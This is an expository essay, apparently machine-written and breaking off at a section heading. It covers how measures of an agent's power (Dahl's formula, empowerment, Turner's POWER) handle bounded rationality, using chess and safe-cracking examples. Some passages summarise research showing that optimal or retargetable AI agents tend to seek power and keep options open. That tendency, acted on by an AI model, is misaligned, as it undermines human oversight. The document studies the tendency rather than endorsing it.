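# Bounded rationality and the measurement of an agent's power

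## Power, agents and the limits of agents

A measure of power quantifies what an agent could bring about from its current position. Political scientists have built such measures since the 1950s, mostly to compare voters, senators and officials. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have built others for robots and for the people whom AI systems assist. Bounded rationality is the study of how agents choose with limited memory, knowledge and time to think. Herbert Simon, the American social scientist who founded the field, also wrote an early paper on measuring political power. Even so, the two subjects developed largely separately, and most measures of power still describe an agent that never overlooks an available action.

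Suppose White is to move in a chess position and can force checkmate in eight moves whatever Black replies. A grandmaster playing White finds the combination and wins. A beginner playing White from the same position loses the queen after a few turns. If power belongs to the position, the two players had equal power, since the same winning line was open to both, but if it belongs to the player in the position, the grandmaster had far more. Ordinary speech supports both answers, since people say that the beginner had a won game and threw it away, and also that he can't beat a decent opponent.

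Simon (1953) described this gap in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, though he was writing about choice, not power. He noted that every chess position is objectively won, lost or drawn, but a player can sort positions only into cruder groups, such as "clearly won" or "won or drawn", depending on how far he has worked out the consequences of each move.

### The vocabulary

An agent is anything that chooses actions based on what it observes and, in most theories, on a goal. A state is a full description of the agent's situation at a moment. In chess, the state consists of where the pieces stand, whose turn it is, and the few facts about earlier moves that the rules depend on. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. A goal is a set of states that the agent might try to reach, such as all positions in which Black is checkmated.

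The same person in the same state will follow different policies for different goals. For example, someone who wants to lose to a child plays differently from someone who wants to win. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026), which concerns AI systems designed to keep people powerful, writes a policy as $\pi(s,g)$, which gives a probability for each action in state $s$ under goal $g$. The paper then defines a person's power in terms of their capability to attain each of many goals. Because $\pi$ models how people behave, it need not be optimal. Replacing it with the best possible policy for each goal would give a different measure with the same notation.

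The word "power" can mean power to, the capacity to bring something about, or power over, the capacity to get other people to do things. Social Theory Applied's *Social Theory and the Problem of Power* (2013) quotes the political theorist Hanna Pitkin, who says that a person can have power to do something alone, while power over takes at least two people. A hermit who can light a fire, for example, has power to but not power over. Pansardi (2011), in *'Power to' and 'Power over'*, argues instead that power to also refers to social relations, and that both are aspects of a single social power. Her argument has some force in chess, where White's power to win is power to win against Black, but it seems weaker for the hermit. The recent formal measures mostly concern power to, with other people as part of the world in which the agent acts.

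Having power also differs from exercising it. A president who never vetoes a bill still has the veto. Not every success is an exercise of power, either. Few would say that a beginner who stumbles into checkmate has shown that he had the power to win. *Studying Power*, from Who Rules America, cites a definition by the sociologist Dennis Wrong that excludes such cases by counting only effects that are "intended and foreseen". This definition involves the agent's mind, since how much an agent can foresee depends on how well it thinks.

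Freedom, autonomy and agency are easily confused with power. Freedom, on one common understanding, is the absence of interference by others. An untrained man is free to run a marathon in under three hours, since nobody stops him from entering, but he lacks the power to do it. A prisoner with a smuggled key has the power to leave his cell but is not free to. This distinction depends on how freedom is defined. The economist Amartya Sen counts what people are really able to do and be, their "capabilities", as a kind of freedom, and the political theorist Keith Dowding has argued that Sen's capabilities reduce to individual power. Autonomy concerns whether an agent's goals and choices are its own. A colonel who carries out orders he would never have given may command great firepower with little autonomy. Agency is the capacity to choose, however effectively. A flood can destroy a town but is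 not an agent, because it chooses nothing, while even the worst player in a chess club is fully an agent.

### Entropy, mutual information and the bit

Some measures of power come from information theory, and their unit is the bit. Entropy expresses how uncertain an outcome is before anyone sees it. If the possible outcomes have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i .$$

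A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a fair draw among four cards has 2 bits, and a coin that always lands heads has none. Mutual information is the amount by which learning one quantity, $X$, reduces on average the uncertainty about another, $Y$:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X).$$

Suppose a woman wants a lever up or down, each with probability one half, and a lamp lights exactly when the lever is up. If her hand is steady, she controls the lamp completely. Before she acts, the entropy $H(Y)$ of the lamp's state $Y$ is 1 bit. Knowing her intention removes all of that entropy, so the mutual information between her intention and the lamp's state is 1 bit. Now suppose her hand is unsteady, and one time in ten the lever ends up opposite to where she wanted it. The lamp still lights half the time, so $H(Y)$ is still 1 bit. But someone who knows her intention remains unsure whether her hand slipped,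 and that uncertainty is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits. The mutual information therefore drops to about 0.53 bits.

That figure assumes that $X$ is what she intended. If $X$ is the position of the lever, the answer is 1 bit again, because the lamp follows the lever perfectly. The wiring, the hand and the lamp are the same in both calculations, but her unsteadiness lowers her measured power by either nearly half a bit or nothing, depending on where we draw the boundary between the agent and the world.

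Simon raised the same boundary problem for theories of choice. He wrote that what theorists call the environment "may lie, in part, within the skin of the biological organism". An animal's top running speed limits what it can do, and any model of its choices has to take that speed as given. Simon proposed treating limits on computation the same way, as constraints on choice alongside the external ones. On this view, the beginner's ignorance of the combination is one of the conditions under which he has to choose at the chessboard, so he does not have the same options as the grandmaster.

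### The first measures of political power

In November 1953, Simon published "Notes on the Observation and Measurement of Political Power" in the *Journal of Politics*. He treated power as a causal relation with a direction, in which A has power over B when A's behaviour causes B's and the reverse is not equally true. This relation is hard to observe because people adjust in advance to what they expect the powerful to do. If legislators drop a bill because they foresee a veto, an observer sees the effect but not the cause. The political scientist Carl Friedrich had already written about such anticipated reactions. They depend on the foresight of the people being influenced, since a possible veto deters legislators only if they foresee it.

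Two years later, James March, then at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, cited Simon's "Notes" in *An Introduction to the Theory and Measurement of Influence* (March, 1955) and thanked Simon for criticism of his model. March studied influence over decisions and doubted that any single-number index of it would be of much use. In one technique he described, two people separately answer a series of two-option questions and are then asked to settle their disagreements. The share of disagreements that each person wins is an index of relative influence.

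March formalised the comparison in 1957. When two roles have the same behaviours to choose from, one has at least as much influence as the other if choosing a given behaviour in that role leaves a set of possible outcomes no larger than choosing it in the other. Suppose a motion passes exactly when the chair votes yes. The chair's yes leaves one possible outcome and an ordinary member's yes leaves two, so the chair has more influence. The comparison does not depend on whether the chair has understood the motion.

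In the same year Robert Dahl of Yale produced the most familiar definition in the field. Dahl, in *The Concept of Power* (1957), considered a man on a street corner who "commands" the drivers to keep to the right. They all do, and he has no power over them, because they would have kept to the right anyway. A policeman who turns the traffic off its usual course does have power over it. So Dahl subtracted what would have happened anyway. If $p_1$ is the probability that B does $x$ when A does $w$, and $p_2$ the probability that B does $x$ when A does not do $w$, the amount of A's power is

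$$M = p_1 - p_2 .$$

Dahl's example is a student, Jones, who has a one in a hundred chance of reading a certain book over the holidays. If Dahl politely asks him to read it, the chance doesn't change, so Dahl's power over Jones by that means is zero. If Dahl threatens to fail him in the course, the chance rises to 99 in a hundred, so $M$ is 0.98.

$M$ is defined for a particular means, which matters when an agent may not think of every means available. Suppose a teacher has the same right to fail Jones but never thinks of threatening to. Her power by means of the threat is 0.98, and her power by means of asking is 0. Dahl's definition gives both numbers correctly but leaves open which of them is her power. The social psychologist Dorwin Cartwright defined one person's power over another as the greatest strength of *any* act that the first could perform at the time. This definition counts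 the threat in full, even though the teacher never thought of it. Taking the maximum over available acts therefore treats the agent as one that would find the best act.

Elsewhere, skill affects Dahl's numbers without having a separate term. He supposes a probability of 0.6 that two-thirds of the Democratic senators will support a bill, rising to 0.8 if Senator Johnson, the majority leader, puts all his skill of manoeuvre behind it. The gain of 0.2 combines the effects of Johnson's office and his talent. A clumsier leader in the same office would presumably score less, and the formula would not show why. With other data, skill can even be mistaken for power. Dahl, March and a colleague ranked 34 senators from their recorded votes, with no record of what each had done before the vote. Dahl recognised the weakness of this method and called it the problem of the chameleon. A senator who takes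 no position, guesses which way the Senate will go and votes accordingly will rank very high while influencing nobody.

Riker (1964), in *Some Ambiguities in the Notion of Power*, compared five formal definitions of power, including March's, Dahl's and Cartwright's, and concluded that they had at least four distinct meanings. He described power as "potential cause" and traced much of the disagreement to different ideas of cause. Some definitions treat a cause as a recipe for one person to manipulate another, while others treat it as the full set of conditions that produce an outcome. In his example, three people have equal chances to influence an outcome and no influence on one another. The index of Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik, which measures power over the outcome of a vote, gives each person a power of 1/3, while Dahl's formula gives each person zero power over each of the others.

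The Shapley–Shubik index also leaves the agent out completely. It takes every order in which the voters could line up behind a proposal, and gives each voter the share of orders in which his vote completes the majority. With 50, 49 and 1 votes and a simple majority needed, the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. The member with 49 votes has no more power than the member with one, which is a fact about the rules that a good index ought to reveal. But the index depends only on the weights and the rule, so if someone who could not count replaced the member with 50 votes, the replacement's power would still be 2/3.

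Riker came closest to identifying the missing variable in a remark on negative power. Dahl's formula can give a negative value. If a son goes swimming whenever his father asks him to stay and mow the lawn, the father's $M$ is −1. Riker replied that the father can still influence his son, as long as he is aware of the spite, because he can order the opposite of what he wants. A father who has not noticed the pattern cannot do this, but his $M$ is also −1.

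Neither Simon nor March seems to have included cognitive limits in their measures of power. March's formal relation compares sets of outcomes and has no term for how well anyone chooses. Simon's reduction of power to causation does not require such a term, and nothing in the way March and Riker took up his work suggests that he added one. March did touch on the matter in a note to the 1955 article, where he separated influence over which alternatives come up from influence over the choice among them. Simon's model of choice similarly distinguishes the alternatives open to an organism from the smaller set it considers. Someone who suggests an option has influence only if the chooser had not already thought of it. But that is a limit of the person being influenced, and these early measures leave out the cognitive limits of the person exercising the influence.

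### The question in exact form

A measure of power is a function $P(s, a, G)$ that takes a state $s$, an agent $a$ and a set of goals $G$ and returns a number. Many such functions start from the chance of attaining each goal. If that chance is

$$\max_{\pi} \Pr(g \mid s, \pi),$$

the best that any policy could achieve, then $a$ has dropped out of the formula, and the grandmaster and the beginner both score 1 for the goal of winning. If it is

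$$\Pr(g \mid s, \pi_a),$$

where $\pi_a$ is the policy that this agent would in fact follow for the goal $g$, the grandmaster might score 0.95 and the beginner 0.1. There are compromises. One can keep the maximum but take it only over policies that the agent could run with the memory and time it has. One can write the agent's memory or fatigue into $s$, as Simon's remark about the skin would suggest, or strike from $G$ the goals that it could never conceive.

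These choices have practical consequences. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham propose AI systems that choose actions by their effect on human power, using a measure that depends on modelled parameters of human behaviour. They warn that a fault in training could give such a system a convenient but inaccurate model of those parameters, leading to a kind of wishful thinking about how much power people have. A measure that takes the maximum over all policies avoids this particular error, but it assigns a beginner at chess the same power as a grandmaster. Should the limits of $a$ then enter $P(s, a, G)$ through the state, the policies open to the agent, the policy it would follow, or the goals, or should they be left out?

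## Measures that assume a perfect chooser

Several of the best-known measures of power don't account for an agent's limits. Empowerment, the POWER measure of the computer scientist Alexander Turner and his colleagues, and simple counts of options all score a situation as if the agent would make the best possible use of it. The formulas for empowerment and POWER each introduce this assumption through a single maximum.

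### Empowerment

In 2005, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, looked for a quantity that any organism or robot could try to increase when it had no particular task. They noted that people strive for money, that high status gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates, and that players of the board game Othello do well to seek mobility, the number of moves open to them. Their proposal treats an agent's actions as the input of a communication channel, and what its sensors register some steps later as the output. Channel capacity is the largest mutual information between the action $A$ and the later sensor reading $S'$ that any distribution $p(a)$ over actions can achieve, and empowerment is the capacity of this particular channel:

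$$\mathcal{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S').$$

If the agent acts for $n$ steps before the reading, $A$ stands for the whole sequence of $n$ actions.

Their first example is an endless grid of square cells. At each step the agent stays put or moves one cell north, south, east or west, and its sensor reports its position. Two steps allow 25 sequences of actions, which end in 13 different cells. Because each sequence always leads to the same cell, the mutual information equals the entropy of the final cell. It is highest when all 13 cells are equally likely, so empowerment is $\log_2 13 \approx 3.70$ bits. If the agent starts in a corner between two walls, where moving into a wall leaves it in place, it can reach only 6 cells, and its empowerment falls to $\log_2 6 \approx 2.58$ bits.

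Choosing among the 25 sequences with equal probability would not quite achieve 3.70 bits in the open. Five of the sequences lead back to the starting cell and only one leads two cells north, so the final cells would not be equally likely, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which Richard Blahut and Suguru Arimoto published separately in 1972, finds the right weights. It starts from any distribution that gives every sequence some probability, such as the uniform one. For each sequence $a$ it calculates how far the results of $a$ differ from the results of the current mixture:

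$$d_a = \sum_{s} p(s \mid a)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s \mid a)}{\sum_b p(b)\,p(s \mid b)} .$$

The algorithm then multiplies $p(a)$ by $2^{d_a}$, rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and repeats until the average of $d_a$ stops changing. The final average is the empowerment. On the open grid, one round is enough. The algorithm multiplies the probability of each sequence that returns to the start by 5, and the probability of the sequence that leads two cells north by 25. After rescaling, every cell has a probability of 1/13.

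When actions have uncertain results, the algorithm needs more rounds. Suppose one button always turns a lamp off, and another turns it on half the time and off otherwise. Pressing the two equally often gives 0.311 bits of mutual information. The algorithm raises the probability of pressing the reliable button until that probability reaches 0.6, where the mutual information peaks at 0.322 bits.

Taking the maximum over $p(a)$ means assuming a perfect agent. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the field, point out that this maximum presupposes a controller that is free to act and follows no behaviour strategy of its own. In a companion paper from 2005, also titled *Empowerment*, Klyubin and colleagues imagine an agent with "free will" that can perform any sequence of actions. So a robot whose faulty program only sends it north still scores 3.70 bits on the open grid,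 because the sequences it will never choose count as much as the others.

Physical and sensory limits, such as a weak arm or poor eyesight, do lower an agent's empowerment. Klyubin and colleagues added a box to the grid that the agent could push, and measured empowerment over five steps. An agent whose sensor also registered the box's position scored up to 7.79 bits near it. An agent that could push the box but not perceive it scored 5.93 bits everywhere, as if the box weren't there. But empowerment is the capacity of a channel that starts at the actuator, the part of the agent that acts on the world, so errors before that point, such as forgetting the plan or miscalculating, don't change it.

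### Plans that react to events

In the original definition, the agent commits to all $n$ actions before taking the first, which engineers call open-loop control. This can understate how much the agent controls. Suppose a faulty timer randomly turns a lamp on or off, and a man then has one chance to press a button that flips it. If he has to decide before the timer acts, the lamp ends up on half the time whatever he decides, so his empowerment is zero. If he can look at the lamp first, he can leave it on or off as he chooses, which is one bit of control.

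Once actions respond to observations, ordinary mutual information no longer measures control, because it also includes the influence of the world on the agent. A clerk who writes down the result of each toss of a coin produces notes that share one bit with every toss, although he affects none of them. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, separates the two directions of influence. For a sequence of actions $A$ and observations $O$, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, write it as

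$$I(A_{1:n} \to O_{1:n}) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(A_{1:i}\,;\,O_i \mid O_{1:i-1}).$$

Each term is the information that the actions so far carry about the current observation, beyond what the earlier observations already gave. For the clerk, every term is zero. The rest of the mutual information comes from the influence of observations on later actions. Philippe Capdepuy defined closed-loop empowerment as the maximum of directed information over agents that may respond to what they observe. The man who looks at the lamp first scores one bit.

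*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) explains why closed-loop empowerment over a whole trajectory is never lower than open-loop empowerment for its final state. Closed-loop empowerment is a maximum over policies that include fixed action sequences, and for those sequences directed information equals mutual information. The trajectory also includes the final state, so information about the trajectory includes any information about the final state.

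Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, defined a related quantity that a variant of the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm can calculate:

$$\mathcal{E}_{PR}(s_0) = \max_{\pi}\; I(S_{T+1}\,;\,S_{1:T}, A_{0:T} \mid s_0),$$

where $\pi$ ranges over policies that may use everything the agent has seen and done so far. They tested it on a simulated robot that had to cross a narrow bridge, with deadly water on both sides and random gusts of wind. Open-loop empowerment dropped towards the middle of the bridge, because many of the fixed sequences ended in the water. A robot that always moved towards higher open-loop empowerment would therefore stay on the cramped near side. Process empowerment rose steadily across the bridge towards the open space beyond. Without wind the two measures agreed, and as the wind grew stronger both fell and the gap between them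 widened.

Process empowerment can also include effects the agent did not cause. Suppose someone disconnects the man's button. He sees the lamp after the timer has set it, and the lamp does not change again. What he saw predicts the final state perfectly, so his process empowerment is one bit, while the directed information from his actions is zero. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that random disturbances count towards their measure. They describe a purer version that leaves out the intermediate observations, but have no equally convenient algorithm for it.

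Feedback also makes the imaginary agent more capable. Unlike the open-loop agent, which acts without observing, the closed-loop agent has a perfect memory and a prepared response to everything that might happen. Suppose wind on the grid can leave the agent in any of five cells after its first step. A two-step plan must then specify a first action and a second action for each of those cells, so there are $5^6 = 15{,}625$ plans, compared with 25 fixed sequences. Taking the maximum assumes that the agent finds the best plan, or the best random mixture of plans, without effort. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) quotes a general definition from Abel and colleagues in which the maximum runs over a set $\Lambda$ of agents. If $\Lambda$ contains every possible agent, the result describes a perfect chooser. A smaller $\Lambda$ could represent a limited one, and bandwidth-limited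 versions of empowerment restrict the maximum in a similar way.

### Average optimal value

Empowerment contains no goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, began with goals and defined power as the ability to achieve a wide range of them. In their model a goal is a reward function $R$, which assigns a number to each state. The optimal value $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward that the best policy collects from state $s$, when each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Their measure, which they write in capitals, averages this over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

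$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right].$$

The formula subtracts the reward for the current state because the agent has no control over already being there. The factor in front keeps the result finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Take a state from which the agent can step to any of three end states, where it then stays for good. Let the reward of each end state be an independent draw from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The best policy goes to the end state with the highest reward, the discounting cancels out, and POWER is the average of the highest of three draws. The highest of $n$ draws is below $x$ with probability $x^n$, so its average is

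$$\int_0^1 (1 - x^n)\,dx = \frac{n}{n+1}.$$

This gives 0.75 for three end states and 0.5 for one. An agent that picked among the three at random would get 0.5 on average, the same as an agent with only one end state. The extra 0.25 comes entirely from the assumption that the agent finds the best of the three.

Turner and colleagues' main theorems concern optimal policies, though they relax the assumption of optimality in an appendix. They prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid immediate death by a ghost.

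*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended this result to agents that do not choose optimally. In its simplified game, Pac-Man can run into the ghost and die, or escape and end up with either a cherry or an apple. Suppose the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and a fruit is best in the other four, so an agent that picks the best outcome usually survives. The proof needs only what Turner and Tadepalli call retargetability, which here means that whenever the agent's utilities lead it to death, swapping the utility of death with that of a fruit leads it to a fruit instead. An agent that always picks the outcome it likes least also has this property, but one that runs into the ghost whatever its utilities does not.

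Turner and Tadepalli kept the same measure of power, and still describe a policy as seeking power when it heads for states with high average optimal value. With rewards drawn uniformly as before, the Pac-Man that always picks what it likes least has a POWER of 2/3 once it is past the ghost with two fruits in reach, compared with 1/2 if the ghost has caught it. But it will take the worse of the two fruits, and the lower of two uniform draws averages 1/3, so by its own utilities it does worse in the state with more POWER.

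### Counting options

The economists Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu gave the counting of options an axiomatic basis in 1990. They wanted to rank sets of options by how much freedom of choice each offers, and they proposed three axioms:

- Any two sets with only one option each offer the same freedom.
- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets does not change how they rank against each other.

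The only ranking that satisfies all three axioms orders sets by the number of options they contain. Under the first axiom, all sets with one option rank equally. Under the third, they stay equal when the same new option is added to each, and repeating this step shows that any two sets of the same size rank equally. The second axiom ranks two options above one, and the third extends this result to larger sets.

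The third axiom is open to doubt. Under the first axiom, a set containing only a blue car ranks equal to one containing only a train. Under the third, the two sets stay equal after each gains a red car, although a car and a train seem to offer more choice than two cars.

In a deterministic environment, empowerment ranks situations the same way, since it is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states that the agent can reach. In their companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues explain why counting actions isn't enough. Different actions may have the same result, as when 25 sequences lead to 13 cells, and an action's result may vary from one occasion to the next. It is also unclear when two results count as different. Turning a page with the left hand reveals the same text as turning it with the right, but the movement feels different. They therefore treat results as different only when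 the agent's own sensors register a difference.

The counting rule does not take a maximum, but the second axiom has a similar effect because it makes every further option add freedom, however badly the agent chooses. The rule counts the ferry in full even for a traveller who has never heard of it.

### The case for leaving the agent out

People often need to evaluate a situation before they know who will be in it. An engineer comparing two control panels may need to know what each allows an operator to do before an operator has been hired. A maximum over all policies measures this. It is also an upper limit on what anyone can achieve. If no policy can open a locked door from the inside, better judgment, training or advice won't help the person in the room open it. When the maximum is high and a particular person achieves little, the gap shows how much training or advice might add.

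Researchers can also calculate such a measure without predicting the agent's behaviour. To calculate empowerment, a researcher needs the probability of each result given each action, and can often estimate these probabilities by trying the actions. A measure based on what a person would actually do requires predicting her behaviour under every goal in the set, including goals she has never had.

Power is still hard to calculate when a measure leaves out psychology and assumes that the agent thinks without effort, because the researcher has to do the computation. The number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps, so ten steps on the grid already allow $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ sequences.

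Another attraction of these measures is that they apply the same standard to every agent. Salge and colleagues note that empowerment stays comparable even if an agent changes its body completely. Such a measure gives the same score to two citizens with the same money, rights and physical abilities, even if one reasons poorly. An official who wanted to equalise opportunities could use the score without judging anyone's intelligence.

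These measures still depend on settings that resemble facts about an agent. Empowerment is calculated over a chosen number of steps. In a maze of 100 cells, Klyubin and colleagues found values between 1 and 2.32 bits for one step and between 4.50 and 6.41 bits for ten. Changing the number of steps can also reverse a ranking. A cell where three short dead ends meet has more empowerment than a corridor cell over one step, but less over ten if the corridor opens into a large hall. POWER requires a discount rate, which represents the agent's patience, and a distribution of reward functions. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only reward is for being in a dead end, the dead end has the greatest possible POWER. So the measures depend on the situation alone only once these settings are fixed, and they treat agents alike only if the settings are the same for all agents.

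The most general argument for these measures is that keeping options open serves almost any goal. Salge and colleagues give the example of a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even with no bottle to open, because they might want to open one later. If one situation offers every outcome that another does, and more, then its best outcome is at least as good for any goal, and so at least as good on average over any distribution of goals. The theorems of Turner and colleagues extend this to some cases where the two sets contain different outcomes but the larger has a copy of the smaller one's structure.

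Even for perfect agents, "almost any goal" is too strong as a general rule, because going where there is more POWER can be a detour. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), describes an environment with uniformly distributed rewards in which one action leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to a POWER of 2/3. The first action is optimal with probability only 1/3, and the second with probability 2/3.

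The argument has a further gap for limited agents. It compares the best outcome in each set, which a limited agent may not find. The corkscrew is of little use to someone who doesn't recognise it. Retargetability closes only part of this gap, because it shows that many imperfect agents would tend to end up with the larger set of options, but not that they would then get more of what they want.

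## What is possible and what an agent is able to do

Suppose Nora has one try at each of three safes. Each has a keypad with 10,000 possible codes and locks for good after a minute. She has memorised the code of the first, the known safe. A machine chose the code of the second, the secret safe, at random, and nobody has told her what it is. The door of the third, the sum safe, shows a long multiplication, and the code is four marked digits from the middle of the answer. Nora can do long multiplication, but this one would take her an hour. The code 4719 happens to open all three safes, but she knows this only about the known safe.

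Typing 4719 would work at every safe, then, but Nora knows this only at the known safe. At the sum safe she could work it out, but not in time.

Empowerment, the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to later states, can miss these differences. Typing 4719 opens the door, and typing anything else leaves it shut. If Nora types 4719 half the time, the door is equally likely to end up open or shut, and what she types determines which, so the capacity is 1 bit. Because the calculation starts from the true state of the safe, and all three keypads and locks work the same way, it gives 1 bit for each.

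A researcher can start instead from what Nora knows, by averaging the channel over the states that she might be in:

$$\bar p(o \mid a) = \sum_{s} b(s)\, p(o \mid s, a).$$

Here $b(s)$ is the probability of state $s$ given her information, $a$ is her action, and $o$ is what happens to the door. At the secret safe, every code now has the same 1 in 10,000 chance of opening the door, so her choice of code makes no difference. She keeps a little control because she can leave the keypad alone and be sure the door stays shut, so the capacity is about 0.00005 bits. At the known safe it is still 1 bit. It is also 1 bit at the sum safe if we assume that Nora reasons ideally, because the numbers on the door allow only one answer.

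Her actual chance of opening the sum safe is about 1 in 10,000, the same as if she guessed. It could be a little better, because she might work out part of the combination in a minute. If she found one of the four digits, her chance would rise to 1 in 1,000.

| | Known safe | Secret safe | Sum safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity from the true state | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Capacity from Nora's information, with ideal reasoning | 1 bit | almost 0 | 1 bit |
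| Chance that Nora opens the door if she tries | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |

### Logical omniscience

Averaging works at the secret safe because Nora's information is compatible with 10,000 states. At the sum safe, her information is compatible with only one state, so there is nothing to average over. She only lacks time. An extra hour at the sum safe would raise her chance from about 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 without giving her any new information about the safe, whereas an extra hour at the secret safe would not help.

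Formal theories of knowledge have the same problem. Jamroga and Ågotnes's *Constructive Knowledge* uses the standard definition, by which an agent knows something in state $q$ if it is true in every state that the agent cannot tell apart from $q$. A multiplication has the same answer in every state, so by this definition Nora knows the code of the sum safe as soon as she reads the door. More generally, she knows everything that follows from what she knows, which philosophers call logical omniscience. The definition also implies that a beginner at chess who knows the rules and can see the board knows whether White can force mate in eight.

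One could treat the answer to the multiplication as random, with 10,000 equally likely values. In 1975 the logician Jaakko Hintikka proposed something similar for theories of knowledge, which he called "impossible possible worlds". The capacity at the sum safe would then be almost 0, which seems right. But in 9,999 of those states the multiplication has a wrong answer, and the researcher has to decide which wrong answers to include. If Nora could work out two of the digits in a minute, only 100 answers should remain. That number doesn't depend on anything she observes, so the researcher has to know beforehand how well she calculates. Redefining the channel can therefore account for ignorance, but to account for a failure to compute, the researcher also needs a separate model of the agent's computing.

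### Lucky hits

Suppose Nora types 4719 at the secret safe on a hunch, and the door opens. According to an argument the philosopher Anthony Kenny made in 1975, this does not show that she was able to open it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) sets out the argument. A hopeless darts player may hit the bull once in a lifetime, but he can't repeat it, because he does not have the ability.

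*Abilities and Success* tries to explain why the temptation persists. A surfer who says beforehand "I can surf that wave" is claiming that doing so is within her control, so a fluke would not prove her right. But it also seems that anyone who did something was able to do it, and that someone who can't do something won't do it. The secret safe casts doubt on the last claim. Before Nora types anything, most people would say that she can't open the door, yet nobody could promise that she won't. *Abilities and Success* connects ability to what an agent's options settle and what they leave open. What Nora's options settle depends on how we describe them, since typing 4719 settles that the door will open and typing a guess does not.

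In Kenny's other example, he can pick out from a pack, on request, a card that is either red or black, but he can't pick out a red one on request, or a black one. This is a problem for the view that being able to do something means doing it in at least one suitable possible world. In any world where he picks a card that is red or black, he picks a red one or a black one, so on this view he would have to be able to pick a red one on request or able to pick a black one on request. Some philosophers have responded by requiring the agent to succeed across a whole set of worlds.

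Probabilities work well for the cards. If the pack is face down, his chance of picking a red or black card is 1, and his chance of picking a given colour is one half. But his capacity computed from the true order of the pack would be 1 bit, meaning full control over the colour, just as the same calculation gives Nora full control over the secret safe.

### Wanting and trying

In *Toward a theory of social power* (1972), the philosopher Alvin Goldman complained that there was no comprehensive framework for asking precise questions about power, such as how far a "power elite" dominates a country. One way to make such questions precise is to ask what would happen if a person wanted a given result. The answer depends on the person's beliefs, because someone who wants to open a safe types whatever code she believes will open it. If Nora had misremembered the code of the known safe as 4791, she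 would type the wrong code every time she wanted to open it. Her chance of success would be 0, which is worse than at the secret safe, where she knows that she has no idea of the code.

Keith Dowding's definition of power also starts from what people want. According to *power and luck* (2012), he defines an actor's power as the probability of getting what they want if they act, across all possible worlds that differ from the actual one only in what other people prefer. This separates power from the luck of wanting what everyone else happens to want, but it can still count a lucky guess as power. A machine chose the code of the secret safe, so the code is 4719 in all of those worlds. If Nora's hunch is 4719 in the actual world, it is presumably 4719 in the others too, and she would score 1. If a banker had chosen the code because he liked the number, the code would vary with his preferences,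 and she would score about 1 in 10,000.

Philosophers have long tried to define ability in this conditional way, by saying that a person is able to do something when she would do it if she tried. Keith Lehrer's counterexample is a man with a pathological aversion to small red sugar balls, which may remind him of drops of blood. He would take one from a bowl if he chose to, but he is unable to touch one because his aversion prevents him from making that choice.

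Mandelkern and two colleagues proposed a refinement in 2017, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. On their account, a person is able to do something if trying some "practically available" action would result in her doing it. If typing 4719 at the secret safe is practically available to Nora, she is able to open all three safes, and the account gives the same answer as a maximum over every action. If her ignorance makes it unavailable, she can open only the known safe and perhaps the sum safe, depending on whether lack of time also makes an action unavailable. Mandelkern and his colleagues do not define practical availability in more basic terms, so their account does not settle whether she is able to open the secret safe or the sum safe.

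### Ability and ableness

The political theorist Peter Morriss distinguished ability from "ableness". Roughly, ability is what a person can do in suitable conditions, and ableness is what she can do in her actual conditions. Philosophers of action make a similar distinction between general and specific abilities. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, without a racquet, still has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability. Likewise, Nora has the ability to open keypad safes, since she can type any code that someone gives her, but she lacks the ableness to open the secret safe.

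Dowding (1990), in *Ableness and ability*, argued that the distinction between ableness and ability fails logically. His test case was the pivotal voter in a committee. Brian Barry had said that such a voter has power in the sense of ableness but not ability, and Dowding argued that the voter has neither. He still thought that a similar distinction, drawn on normative grounds, was important for understanding power and liberty.

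The sum safe example gives Dowding's view some support. Nora fails because the safe's lock allows only one minute and she needs an hour to do the multiplication. She could open the door if the lock allowed enough time or if she multiplied fast enough. If we take her speed as given and attribute the failure to the lock, she has the ability but lacks the ableness. If we instead take the time limit as given, she seems to lack the ability. The facts of the case are consistent with both descriptions, and the choice between them may depend on what we want to hold her responsible for.

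### Success across situations

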